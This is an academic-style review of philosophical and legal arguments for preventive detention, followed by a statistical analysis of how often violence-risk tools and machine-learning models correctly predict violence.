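Schoeman (1981), in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous*, used the comparison with quarantine to support a civil form of detention. The state would need a valid standard for measuring the threat each person poses. It would reassess detainees frequently and release them once the threat had passed. He thought they would escape the stigma of criminal detention because the process would be civil. He also held that quarantine raises the same worry about slighting a person's moral autonomy as detention does. Practical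 and legal problems remained, however, so he did not recommend adopting the practice.

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso go further and reject desert altogether, because they deny that people have the kind of free will that could make them deserve to suffer for what they do. In *Crime Protection and Compassion*, Pereboom (2021) instead bases incapacitation on the right of self-defence and defence of others. Caruso places this within a theory of public health, in which the state also works to change the social conditions that lead to crime. *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism* (2023) makes clear that he does not claim detention is justified simply because it produces the best results overall.

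The theory gives detainees strong claims against the state. Officials must choose the least restrictive measure that will protect the public. Since nobody deserves to suffer, detention must be comfortable, with family visits, paid work, training and therapy, and it must end when the person is safe to release. But without desert, the theory also lacks the upper limit that Morris relied on. A persistent and violent offender might never be released, while a man who killed once, in circumstances that will never recur, might be released almost immediately, although Pereboom does allow some punishment for deterrence. Proportionality in self-defence would rule out confining a pickpocket for life, but it sets no fixed term for anyone.

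Corrado objects that indefinite detention and detention before any crime are both essential to the model. Psychopathy illustrates the difficulty, because clinicians often diagnose it at a very young age. A critic to whom Caruso has replied points out that locking up such children as soon as they seem a serious threat would be an obvious policy under the model, but would contradict its humane spirit. Requiring the least restrictive measure would protect most of them from detention, since supervision or therapy would usually be enough. If a child was reliably predicted to be dangerous and nothing milder worked, only Slobogin's act requirement would prevent detention, at least until the child committed such an act.

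### Paying the people detained

Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a community may restrict people for the danger they pose only if it compensates them for the resulting disadvantage. It may forbid someone with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel, even though he might drive all his life without harming anyone. But it must then compensate him, for example by covering what taxis cost him beyond the cost of running a car. Nozick applies the same principle to preventive detention. Because the public gains the safety, it must compensate the people it restrains for the disadvantages it imposes, and it should leave them free if it will not pay.

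A government that had to compensate every detainee would at least have a financial reason to notice mistaken confinements, which the public overlooks. Schoeman and Corrado have both supported compensation. The philosopher Richard Lippke thinks it is politically infeasible and doubts that money would do much for people who remain locked up.

Slobogin proposes treatment instead of compensation, because voters will accept it and it may bring release closer. But people who would never have offended have the best claim to compensation, and for them treatment is a poor substitute. They have lost time, and they don't need treatment for dangerousness.

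### Where a disease differs from a choice

Quarantine can rest on uncertain predictions, as preventive detention does. This weakens the natural objection to comparing them, which is that a laboratory can test for a virus but not for a robbery someone has yet to decide on. Meyerson notes that Australian law lets officials quarantine healthy people who have merely been exposed to an infection. Most of them may never fall ill. Sometimes the law also has to predict choices. According to the American Constitution Society (2014), a US legal organisation, a state cannot confine someone just for having tuberculosis. It must also show that the person will not comply with treatment voluntarily.

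In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Douglas looks for a difference that would make detention worse than quarantine in every case. He considers six candidates and rejects them all. One is that calling a person dangerous can help to make him dangerous. Quarantine can also make people dangerous, when officials house healthy people with infected ones. Another is that detention prevents less harm. But detaining an unrepentant terrorist prevents at least as much harm as quarantining someone who merely lives in an area with an outbreak and has met nobody infected.

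The most serious candidate is respect, which is close to Morse's argument from autonomy. Perhaps the state should reason with a robber rather than lock him up. Douglas answers that the state puts barriers down the middle of motorways without insulting drivers, and that it can both detain a man and reason with him. Unlike a barrier, which barely affects a careful driver, detention deprives a harmless man of his ordinary life. Douglas would say that this makes detention more harmful but not more disrespectful. He seems right, but the harm is a large part of what people object to. His conclusion is also limited, since he leaves open whether detention is typically worse than quarantine.

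The analogy with public health can lead courts to accept weaker procedures. In *The Jurisprudence of Prevention* (1989), the legal scholar Edward Richards traced a line of US Supreme Court decisions that adopted the idea of a right of societal self-defence from public health law. The Court also accepted that judges could defer to outside experts, and that a court could review a restriction after it had begun instead of holding a full hearing beforehand. These procedures are easier to defend when a few days' delay could let an epidemic spread and a test will soon correct a mistake.

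Slobogin also accepts the distinction Morse's side draws between a disease carrier and a robber. He classes carriers of highly contagious diseases as undeterrable, but not ordinary repeat offenders, so on his account quarantine gives the state no reason to hold a robber after his sentence ends.

Quarantine and preventive imprisonment also end differently. A person exposed to a virus can go home once the incubation period has passed without symptoms, whatever officials think of his character. A robber's good behavior in prison is only weak evidence of how he will behave after release, so his release depends on another prediction.

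## The view that a person's own conduct can open them to prevention

A third group of scholars think that the difference between carrying a disease and choosing to do harm should largely decide what the state may do. They agree with Morse that a forecast alone does not normally justify restricting a responsible person. But they think a person can lose the right to object through his own culpable conduct, even if he deserves no punishment or has already served the prison term he deserved. Corrado came close to this idea in 1996, while looking for a middle ground between detaining dangerous people and leaving them alone. Detention disturbed him because someone who can still choose freely "has not yet forfeited his right to do so", which suggests that he could forfeit it.

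### The comparison with self-defence

*Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* restates Ferzan's theory through two cases in which a defender might have to kill someone to save his own life. In the first, a man points a gun at the defender and says he will shoot. In the second, adapted from Nozick, the defender is at the bottom of a well when his enemy pushes a heavy man down it. The defender will die when the man lands on him, unless he first disintegrates the man with a ray gun. Philosophers disagree about whether he may do so. The falling man has done nothing, so if the defender may kill him, it is because nobody can fairly ask the defender to put the man's life before his own.

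Ferzan argues that the gunman, by choosing to threaten the defender, gives up his right not to be stopped. He can't complain that he might have missed or changed his mind, or that the police might have arrived in time. She calls this liability, meaning a limited forfeiture of rights through one's own conduct. Morse objects to detention because the person might still decide well. On Ferzan's account, the gunman has already decided, and so has allowed others to act on the prediction that he will carry out his decision.

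Ferzan (2012), in *Culpable Aggression*, sets out more exactly when an attacker has no complaint against being killed in self-defence. The attacker must form an intention to kill, or to act with reckless disregard for the defender's life, and must have no justification or excuse. The defender must also need to kill him to survive. She extends this to someone who knows that his behaviour may make the defender believe these conditions are met, so a man who waves an unloaded gun at a stranger has no complaint if the stranger shoots him.

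Ferzan argues that a person who has lost the right to complain about his intended victim's self-defense has also lost the right to complain when the state steps in to protect that victim. She does not claim that the state is defending itself when it stops a bomber. The disease carrier resembles the falling man, so quarantine would need a different justification.

The comparison between self-defense and prevention by the state is weakest on timing. The victim of a gunman has seconds to act, while the state may learn of a plot months before the attack. Ferzan accepts that the state's time and resources may change which measures it can use, but she does not accept that they restore the plotter's right to complain.

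### The act, the restrictions and the way out

Under Ferzan's scheme, a fact-finder would have to establish that the person has a culpable intention to cause harm or to risk it unjustifiably, that he has done something to further that intention, and that he still plans to complete the crime. A long criminal record does not meet these conditions.

The act matters less than the comparison with a gunman might suggest. Ferzan requires an act mainly for the sake of legality, because police who could intervene on intentions alone would be likely to abuse the power. If any step towards the crime is enough, a man who intends to poison his neighbour could meet the requirement by buying weedkiller. The case against him would then depend almost entirely on what the fact-finder thought he meant to do with it.

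Ferzan uses the control orders that Britain introduced in 2005 to show what the state might do short of locking someone up. The Home Secretary could impose them on anyone he had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. The orders could restrict what a person owned, where he worked, whom he met and when he left home, and subject him to searches and electronic monitoring. In 2011 the government announced that it would replace them with measures that Ferzan considers much the same. She does not recommend copying the British system, and hers would require more than a minister's suspicion. An agency would supervise the person only to prevent the particular crime he had planned. It would review the supervision at set times and end it once the person showed that he no longer intended to commit the crime.

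In principle, the person can end the restrictions by changing his mind, whereas nobody can change the age or criminal record behind a risk score. But a change of mind is hard to prove. A gunman can drop his gun, but a man whose chemicals the police have seized has nothing left to give up, and a patient plotter would cooperate with his supervisors just as a reformed one would. Much therefore depends on who has to prove the change. As Corrado explains, Foucha stayed confined under a law that required him to prove he was no longer dangerous, although an older rule had put the burden on the state. If Ferzan's scheme put the burden on the person under supervision, he might rarely be able to end the restrictions, even after changing his mind.

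### How sure the state must be

Ashworth objects that a government can get round the presumption of innocence simply by passing laws that allow civil orders. Ferzan finds two complaints in this. The first is that only a criminal trial may decide whether someone is to blame. She rejects it because other bodies already make such decisions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pursues fraud in civil proceedings, and few people think that prosecutors must always act first. The complaint has more force once a prosecution has started, because the state should then neither prejudge the verdict nor ignore an acquittal.

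The second complaint is that people facing civil restrictions should have the same protections as criminal defendants. Ferzan considers only the standard of proof, and most of her reasons favour a lower one, clear and convincing evidence. Punishment condemns a person, while prevention aims only to protect others, so someone wrongly restricted has a weaker complaint than someone wrongly punished. A wrongful conviction may also leave the real offender free, but when a court wrongly finds that someone plans a crime, there may be no plot at all. And if it misses a real plot, people suffer a harm that it could have prevented. Ferzan still tentatively prefers proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because the state has far greater resources than the individual and governments tend to overreact to threats.

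Her argument is a good answer to von Hirsch's comparison with wrongful conviction when the restriction is a ban on buying certain chemicals. It is less convincing for long detention, which takes as many years from a harmless man as a prison term would, whether or not anyone means to condemn him.

### Losing the presumption after a conviction

Ferzan's theory applies only to people with a plan, so it does not cover the robber who has served his sentences and will probably rob again but has no robbery in mind. Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, proposes another form of forfeiture that might cover him. The state must normally presume that a responsible person will obey the law, and this presumption protects him from long-term preventive detention. Walen argues that a court may take away the presumption as part of a person's punishment, just as it may take away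 his liberty.

*A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* limits this penalty to people convicted of a very serious crime or a string of serious crimes. The penalty lasts for a set period, which must be proportionate to the crime. Suppose a court sends a bomber to prison for ten years and removes the presumption for fifteen. For the five years after his prison term, the state may detain him if he is dangerous. It must then release him, even if he is still predicted to be dangerous. Throughout, he remains a responsible agent whom the state can punish for any new crime.

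Von Hirsch asked what a past conviction adds if the forecast would be just as good without it. Walen answers that the conviction changes what the state owes the person, whether or not it improves the forecast. He can also answer Duff, who thinks that someone who has completed his sentence regains the civic trust that others enjoy. On Walen's view, the bomber is still serving his sentence after leaving prison, because the loss of the presumption was part of it.

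If the bomber deserved fifteen years in prison, Walen's scheme comes close to Norval Morris's limiting retributivism. If he deserved only ten, the last five need some other justification. Walen could say that the court gave every bomber the same penalty, fifteen years without the presumption, and that detention is only a possible consequence. But a dangerous bomber loses five years to detention under that penalty, while a harmless one loses very little.

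The presumption stands for a person who has not been convicted. Walen (2013), in *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, a review of an essay collection of that name, says the state may act against such a person on a prediction only when the harm is imminent and there is no alternative. If the police can watch him and would probably catch him committing an inchoate offence before he hurt anyone, they may not detain him. Walen disagrees here with Ferzan, who would let the state restrict a plotter before the attack was imminent.

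The philosopher Victor Tadros challenges the presumption itself. He points out that people act on predictions about how children will behave, so they need a reason not to do the same with adults. He imagines a man who knocks at a hostel on a freezing night. Most of the residents are black, and the man is known to be racist and violent and to have little self-restraint. Jane, who decides whom to admit, turns him away, although he may fall seriously ill from the cold. Tadros thinks readers will support her at least as readily if the man is responsible as if he is psychotic, because a responsible man could have made himself less dangerous.

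Walen replies that Jane has a special duty to the residents, while the state owes equal concern to the person it detains and to the people he threatens. Walen also doubts that readers would judge the man so harshly if he held violent views but had never acted on them. If the man has been violent before, then on Walen's own theory he may have forfeited the presumption. The first reply seems the strongest, although the state might still take Jane's decision as a model for keeping a man away from one building, since her refusal leaves him free to go anywhere else.

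### Whether the law needs a third way

In 2014 Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, published a short critique of Ferzan called "Do We Need a 'Third Way'?" The existing two ways are punishment and civil commitment, and Husak's other work gives reasons to think that punishment could do what a third way would. He holds that an offender's culpability permits the state to punish him, but that part of the reason for doing so is to prevent crime. *Lifting the Cloak* (Husak 2011) concludes that suitably modified forms of preventive detention are defensible, and that anyone with serious objections of principle to them will probably object to punishment on similar grounds. In a later chapter, which Walen discusses, Husak suggests extending the criminal law to people with "traits that predict future dangerousness", provided the traits are under their control. This condition would presumably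 allow the law to consider that someone keeps a store of explosives, but not a person's age.

Ferzan had already argued for keeping punishment and prevention apart. In *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, Alexander and Ferzan (2011) give several reasons why people do not deserve punishment for crimes they have yet to carry out. A planner can change his mind. His intention is always conditional, since he would presumably call off the robbery if he saw a police car outside the shop. He may waver for weeks, and nobody knows what circumstances would aggravate or excuse the act if he carried it out. In *Inchoate Crimes at the Prevention/Punishment Divide*, Ferzan (2011) argues that a preventive system can take account of these things as they develop, as the criminal law cannot. If the planner gives up, the restrictions can end, whereas a sentence for planning would continue. She sees no "right to be punished"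 that would favour a criminal trial, and no reason why legislators could not give a preventive system the same procedural guarantees.

Ferzan has the stronger argument about release dates, at least against fixed sentences. But the more of these guarantees her system includes, the more it resembles a criminal court, and the harder it is to dismiss Husak's question.

Her position also has to explain how a plan can be too tentative to deserve punishment yet serious enough to justify taking away a man's liberty. She and Alexander answer that a culpable intention can expose someone to preventive force without making him deserve to suffer. This explains why a bystander may knock down the gunman, whether or not he deserves to be hurt. It works less well for a man who is months away from acting, because if his intention is as conditional and unsettled as they say, he has not yet decided in the way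 the gunman has.

Other critics think the culpability requirement rules out too much prevention. In *A Consequentialist Framework for Prevention*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson agrees with Husak that the criminal law may be used for prevention, but argues that good enough consequences can justify preventive coercion even when a person has done nothing culpable. She suggests that this approach might protect liberty and equality better than the present one, which depends on whether a person is "mad or bad".

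### A bomb plot that stalls

Suppose a sane man with no criminal record buys chemicals for a bomb and writes a plan to attack a railway station. He then stalls, and the chemicals sit in his garage for four months until his sister finds the plan and calls the police.

Morse would ask what crime the man has committed. Local law determines whether buying the chemicals is an attempt or a lesser offence. If it is a crime, a court may punish him as much as he deserves, which might not be much, and must release him when his sentence ends, even if he still means to go ahead. If it is not, the police may watch him but must otherwise wait. The four months support Morse's case for waiting, since the man may reconsider in that time.

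Slobogin requires either a crime or imminently risky conduct, and a plan that has not advanced for four months hardly looks imminent. If buying the chemicals was a crime, the man's risk would help determine his sentence within the range for that offence. A risk tool developed on ordinary offenders would be of little use in assessing a would-be bomber, so the state might have to rely on his past conduct, which consists only of buying the chemicals. The delay would count in his favour because it makes an attack less likely. To detain him outside the criminal system, the state would also have to show that punishment could not deter him, which might be true if he expected to die in the explosion.

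Ferzan would allow the state to act now if the man still plans the attack, even if he has broken no law. The delay could mean that he has given up or that he is waiting for a detonator, and under the standard she tentatively prefers, the state could not restrict him if there were reasonable doubt that he still planned the attack. Without such doubt, the state could seize the chemicals, search the garage and keep him away from the station until he abandoned the plan. Walen would leave the presumption in place and tell the police to watch the man and prosecute him if they can. But if the man had an earlier conviction for a bombing and the period set by the court was still running, the state could detain him as soon as his sentence ended, and the plan would count only as evidence that he was dangerous.

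The verdicts change again if the man burned the plan and poured the chemicals away before the police arrived. On Ferzan's view, the state would have no ground for restricting him, because he no longer intends any harm. Morse's view would still allow a prison sentence if buying the chemicals was a crime, unless the law excuses people who turn back. Slobogin could also accept a conviction, but would probably release him after the minimum term.

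## How often predictions of violence are right

Slobogin would let the state imprison someone to prevent harm only if the chance of serious harm was at least about even. To apply that rule, or any other numerical one, a court has to know how often a finding of "high risk" is right. Von Hirsch argued against preventive confinement using a Californian projection that was right one time in nine. Results like that are normal when the harm is rare, for arithmetical reasons that Morse, Slobogin and Ferzan would all have to accept.

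### A thousand defendants

Suppose 1,000 defendants are awaiting trial and 30 of them would commit a violent felony if released, a base rate of 3 per cent. A risk tool flags 40 per cent of those 30 people and 9.2 per cent of the other 970. Both rates are realistic, since Pollanen found almost exactly these for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, in the records of 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida.

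The tool correctly flags 12 of the 30 violent defendants. It also wrongly flags about 89 people, because its 9.2 per cent error rate applies to the much larger group who would not be violent. Only 12 of the 101 flags are right, so the PPV is about 12 per cent. A court that detained everyone with a flag would hold between eight and nine people for each one who would have been violent. This figure is called the number needed to detain, and it equals 1 divided by the PPV. Most of the violence would still happen, because the 18 violent defendants the tool missed would go free.

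The tool's overall accuracy does not show this. The tool classifies 893 of the 1,000 defendants correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would classify 970 correctly. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call accuracy a coarse and often misleading measure for this reason.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Write π for the base rate, s for the share of violent people whom the tool flags, and q for the share of harmless people whom it flags. Correct flags then make up sπ of the whole group and false ones q(1 − π), so

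PPV = sπ / [sπ + q(1 − π)]

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a simpler version in terms of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (s / q) × [π / (1 − π)]

The ratio s/q, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the tool is to flag someone who will do the harm than someone who will not. Multiplying the odds of violence before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the example, the odds start at 30 to 970, or about 1 to 32, and the flag multiplies them by about 4.3. A flagged defendant is roughly four times as likely to be violent as the average defendant, but will probably still do no harm.

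### The Likelihood Ratio Wall

Pollanen runs the formula backwards to find how large the likelihood ratio must be for a flag to reach a chosen PPV. If α is the chosen PPV, then

likelihood ratio ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

The required ratio rises steeply as the harm becomes rarer:

| Chosen PPV | Ratio needed at a base rate of 10% | At 5% | At 3% | At 2% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 |
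| 50% | 9 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 |

In most US jurisdictions, police arrest between 2 and 5 per cent of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At those rates, a risk assessment tool needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to 49 for its flags to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6, and he calls the gap the Likelihood Ratio Wall. He uses 50 per cent as a familiar benchmark and does not claim that the law requires it.

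The mathematics is a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem that epidemiologists have long used for screening tests, so any dispute must be about the estimated likelihood ratio of 2 to 6. The evidence for that estimate is fairly thin. The COMPAS ratio comes from one county, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 5.8, and Pollanen infers the rest of the range from studies that report a different measure. The ratio also depends on where the tool's users set the cut-off. If a court flagged only the very highest scores, its flags might be right more often. Pollanen accepts this but replies that such a tool would flag hardly anyone and miss most of the violent defendants. With current data, flags that are usually right probably can't also catch a good share of the violence.

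The 12 per cent figure is also a projection. In the Broward data, 17.3 per cent of people met a broader definition of violent reoffending, and the COMPAS flag was right 47 per cent of the time. Pollanen assumes that the tool would have the same likelihood ratio for a narrower and rarer outcome, which the Broward data can't confirm. He also counts rearrests, which are an imperfect measure of violence.

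Recalibrating a tool means adjusting its stated probabilities to match what earlier defendants did. If people rated at 40 per cent turn out to offend 12 per cent of the time, the developer relabels them as 12 per cent. This gives the judge better information but leaves the ranking of defendants unchanged. Pollanen proves that any adjustment that preserves the ranking also preserves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding cut-off. The same 101 defendants end up above the cut-off, and the same 12 of them are dangerous. Distinguishing dangerous defendants more accurately requires new information about them, and Pollanen worries that his results will encourage governments to collect it more intrusively.

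The strongest objection, in Pollanen's view, is that the base rate among all defendants may be higher than the studies show, because researchers can observe only the defendants whom judges release, and judges presumably detain the most dangerous ones. Pollanen suggests that this makes his analysis conservative, but a higher base rate would lower the likelihood ratio a flag needs to be right half the time. His better answer is that the base rate would have to be much higher to change his conclusion. If it were 6 per cent instead of 3, a flag would still need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be right half the time.

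Predictions are also right much more often when the outcome is common. Between 20 and 30 per cent of released defendants are rearrested for some offence. At a base rate of 25 per cent, a flag with the COMPAS likelihood ratio of 4.3 would be right almost 60 per cent of the time. A tool can therefore perform fairly well in a study of rearrest for any crime and still be wrong about most of the people it labels violent.

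A judge usually has more evidence about a defendant than a tool's flag, and each further piece multiplies the odds again. Starting from odds of 1 to 32, a flag with a ratio of 4.3 and a second piece of evidence with a ratio of 8 would together bring the odds to about even. This works only if the second piece is independent of the first, so an old conviction that the tool has already counted adds nothing. A statement of intent might add a great deal, because few people who mean no harm calmly tell both a psychologist and a brother that they will kill a named man. The strength of such evidence is hard to measure because the cases are rare and varied. But the arithmetic suggests that low starting odds are mainly an obstacle to detaining people on entries in a file, and less of one to Ferzan's scheme, in which the court must find that the person has a plan.

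### When the police watch one group more closely

The police create many of the records that pretrial tools count. Pollanen models what happens when officers watch one neighbourhood more closely than another. In both neighbourhoods, 3 per cent of people would be violent. The tool counts ten risk markers, such as earlier arrests. Violent people have markers at the same rate in both places. Among everyone else, 15 per cent have any given marker in the lightly policed neighbourhood, and 35 per cent in the heavily policed one.

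With the same cut-off for everyone, the tool correctly flags 62.4 per cent of the violent people in each neighbourhood. But it wrongly flags 1.1 per cent of the harmless people where policing is light and 14.8 per cent where it is heavy. The PPV is therefore 64 per cent in the first neighbourhood and 11 per cent in the second, although the two are equally violent. This gap comes from the records, so it can arise even if the developer did nothing unfair.

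Pollanen chose these numbers to show the mechanism, so the size of the gap in positive predictive value (PPV) is not evidence about any real tool. The likelihood ratio in the lightly policed neighbourhood is about 57, roughly ten times the highest he attributes to tools in use. He also assumes that heavier policing adds no markers to the files of violent people. When he relaxes this assumption, the gap shrinks from sixfold to about fivefold. The direction of the effect seems much more secure than its size. The difference in false positive rates between black and white defendants in Broward County fits the model, but Pollanen doesn't claim that policing caused it.

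### Why a good AUC can go with a low PPV

Studies of risk tools usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool rates a random person who offends as riskier than a random person who does not. A tool that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Researchers like the measure because it doesn't depend on a cut-off or a base rate, which makes it easier to compare tools across different groups.

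That independence also makes the AUC of little use to a judge. It compares the scores of one person from each group, as if offenders and non-offenders were equally common, but a judge in the example above faces 970 harmless defendants and 30 violent ones. By Pollanen's approximate figures, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 might have a PPV of 70 per cent if half the people offend, 25 per cent if a tenth do, and 10 per cent if 3 per cent do.

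*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (Martínez-Garay, 2023) compares two hypothetical tools that both have an AUC of 0.75. Of the people the first tool labels high-risk, 15 per cent reoffend, compared with 50 per cent for the second. The tools rank people equally well, but a judge deciding on a sentence would want to know which one had produced a high-risk label.

Even a model with an excellent AUC can be wrong about most of the people it flags if violence is rare among them. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, predicted violence among 346 hospital patients with schizophrenia in China and reached an AUC of 0.87. At the cut-off they report, their model caught 78 per cent of the violent patients and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of just under 5. More than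 a third of these patients were violent, so about 70 per cent of those flagged would be violent. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 3 per cent, only about 13 per cent of flagged defendants would be.

### What the reviews found

The most cited figures come from *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), which combined 73 samples from 13 countries, covering about 24,800 people. Evaluators had assessed each person with one of nine common tools, and nearly a quarter of the people offended over an average follow-up of about four years. For tools designed to predict violence, the median AUC was 0.72 and the median PPV was 41 per cent, and the middle half of the samples had PPVs between 27 and 60 per cent. For tools designed to predict sexual offences, the median PPV was 23 per cent.

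Fazel and colleagues counted people at moderate risk as flagged, along with those at high risk, although later writers, including Martínez-Garay, treat the 41 per cent as the accuracy of a "high risk" label. The violence tools flagged 92 per cent of the people who became violent and 64 per cent of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. In the median sample, 32 per cent of people were violent, so a flag raised the probability of violence from about a third to about two-fifths. Most of the 41 per cent therefore reflects how common violence was in these groups. A flag for high risk alone would presumably be right more often, but it would miss more of the people who became violent.

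Martínez-Garay also argues that forecasts have improved little in forty years. Clinical predictions of danger lost credibility in the 1970s and 1980s partly because studies found that only about one in three was right, and she notes that the positive predictive value (PPV) of modern tools, the share of their predictions of violence that prove correct, is still usually below a half. She is right that errors remain common, but PPV depends on the base rate of violence, so comparing old and new figures cannot show whether forecasters have become more skilled unless the groups studied were about equally violent.

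*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 patients, mostly men, who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. Four tools had enough independent tests to combine. Their average AUC for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result came from a list of ten items about the patient's history, which did about as well as the longer tool it belongs to. Only nine studies reported figures such as PPV, the share of people predicted to reoffend who did, which for violence ranged from 30 to 74 per cent.

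Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias. They concede that their checklist, designed for general medicine, may be too strict for studies of crime. Still, 19 of the studies had fewer than 100 patients. Only one of the 50 checked whether the tool's stated probabilities matched what happened, so the others could have missed a tool that reported twice everyone's true risk.

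Newer work has found roughly similar accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 from a review of six pretrial tools, and 0.57 to 0.75 from the larger studies in a review of sentencing tools. They conclude that the tools have predictive power, but that the evidence is too weak to say which are the most reliable or how well they would work elsewhere. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026) updated FoVOx, a tool for patients leaving secure hospitals, using data on 906 people and 172 violent offences. The tool's predicted probabilities matched the outcomes well up to about 50 per cent. After a correction for testing it on the people used to build it, the tool scored 0.72 on a ranking measure much like the AUC, the same as the median that Fazel and colleagues found in 2012.

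Some of the false positives in these studies may not be mistakes. If a hospital rates a patient as high risk and then supervises him closely, the supervision may prevent him from becoming violent. Ogonah and colleagues point out that researchers can't distinguish this patient from one who was never dangerous. This effect would make tools look less accurate than they are. Fazel and colleagues looked for it by comparing studies that followed people forward from an assessment, in which high-risk people had probably received extra help, with studies that scored old files. They found no difference in accuracy, which suggests that the effect is not large, although they say that only clinical trials could settle the question.

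Hardly any evidence of this kind exists for terrorism. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025) found 20 studies of six tools designed for extremists. All 20 studies used people whose outcomes the researchers already knew, so none tested whether a tool could predict an attack. A court judging the man who stored chemicals in his garage would have no sound figure for any of these tools' PPV. Terrorist attacks are also much rarer than violent felonies by defendants on bail, so a tool would need a correspondingly higher likelihood ratio.

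### Clinicians, judges and machine learning

These results are poor, but tools still do better than professionals judging without them. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies that compared the two directly, with 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools were more accurate for violent offences, sexual offences and offending of any kind, even after the researchers allowed for bias in the studies. The claim now has firmer support than it did when Viljoen surveyed nine systematic reviews and described the nature and quality of the evidence as unclear.

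Statistical prediction is modestly more accurate than clinical judgement. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* cites a 2000 review of 136 studies that found statistical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate across many subjects. A 2006 review of 67 studies found it 17 per cent more accurate for violence and crime.

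A third method, structured professional judgement, lies between the two. A clinician works through a fixed list of risk factors and then decides how dangerous the person is, without adding up a score. Fazel and colleagues found that actuarial tools did no better than this method. The advantage over unaided opinion may therefore come more from making every evaluator consider the same relevant facts than from calculating a score. These findings only partly support Slobogin's rules of evidence, which restrict the prosecution's use of clinicians. On this evidence, courts have good reason to distrust an expert's unaided impression, but little reason to prefer a score to a structured assessment.

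According to Palo Alto University, a 2013 analysis found that studies by the designers of a risk assessment tool reported about twice the predictive validity that independent studies did. None of the 25 studies that a designer co-wrote or wrote disclosed the conflict of interest.

Judges are harder to compare with tools, because a judge's decision reflects more than a forecast and nobody sees what a detained person would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that largely avoided this problem. Courts had assigned cases at random to strict and lenient judges, so the researchers could use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate what some of the strict judges' detainees would have done. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per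 cent risk. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people on minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people on serious ones. In simulations, using a machine-learning model cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without more detention, or detention by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. But "crime" here mostly meant failure to appear in court, which is far more common than violence and easier to record.

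A 2025 study by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the opposite result for the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score widely used before trial. The assessment's recommendations produced more false positives than the judges' decisions. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns a purpose-built model in a simulation and the second a basic tool in actual use. Neither shows that algorithms are generally better or worse than judges.

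Machine learning has not clearly beaten simple scales at predicting crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence mixed and suggest that the type of data may be the reason. Complex models do best with data such as images or text, where they can find patterns that a simple formula misses, but a court file contains a short list of facts, such as age, convictions and pending charges. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) lists machine-learning studies with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.82. Seven of these studies tried a generalised linear model, which is a fairly simple type of statistical formula, and it performed best in five of them.

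The Chinese hospital study fits this explanation. The best of the six algorithms that Meng and colleagues tried was a form of logistic regression, a standard method that predates machine learning. Accuracy rose when they added nurses' weekly notes on things such as anger and insomnia to the patient's history. A judge at a bail hearing has no comparable recent observations. Suicide, another rare outcome, has proved just as hard to predict. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025) found the algorithms no better than traditional scales. Among people who later died by suicide or went to hospital after harming themselves, the algorithms had rated more than half as low risk.

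### Finding people who are safe to release

The best defence of risk tools is that, despite these limits, they could screen out people who do not need to be held. In the review by Fazel and colleagues, 91 per cent of the people whom the violence tools rated as low risk did not become violent. By their calculation, an institution could release ten such people for each one who went on to be violent. They conclude that the tools could be used for this kind of screening, but should not decide detention, sentencing or release by themselves.

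A high figure of this kind can mean little when few people would do harm anyway. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, 98 per cent of those without a flag would do no harm, compared with 97 per cent of all defendants, so the tool adds almost nothing to the case for releasing them. The tools were much more informative in the groups that Fazel and colleagues studied, where about a third of the people in a typical sample became violent, compared with about a tenth of those rated low risk.

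Whether a finding of low risk helps someone depends on what would happen without it. In *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Douglas and his colleagues, including Pugh and Fazel, describe a patient whom a hospital will keep unless someone shows that he is safe. A low score may be the evidence that gets him out. A prisoner whose sentence is about to end will go free anyway, so a tool can only make his position worse.

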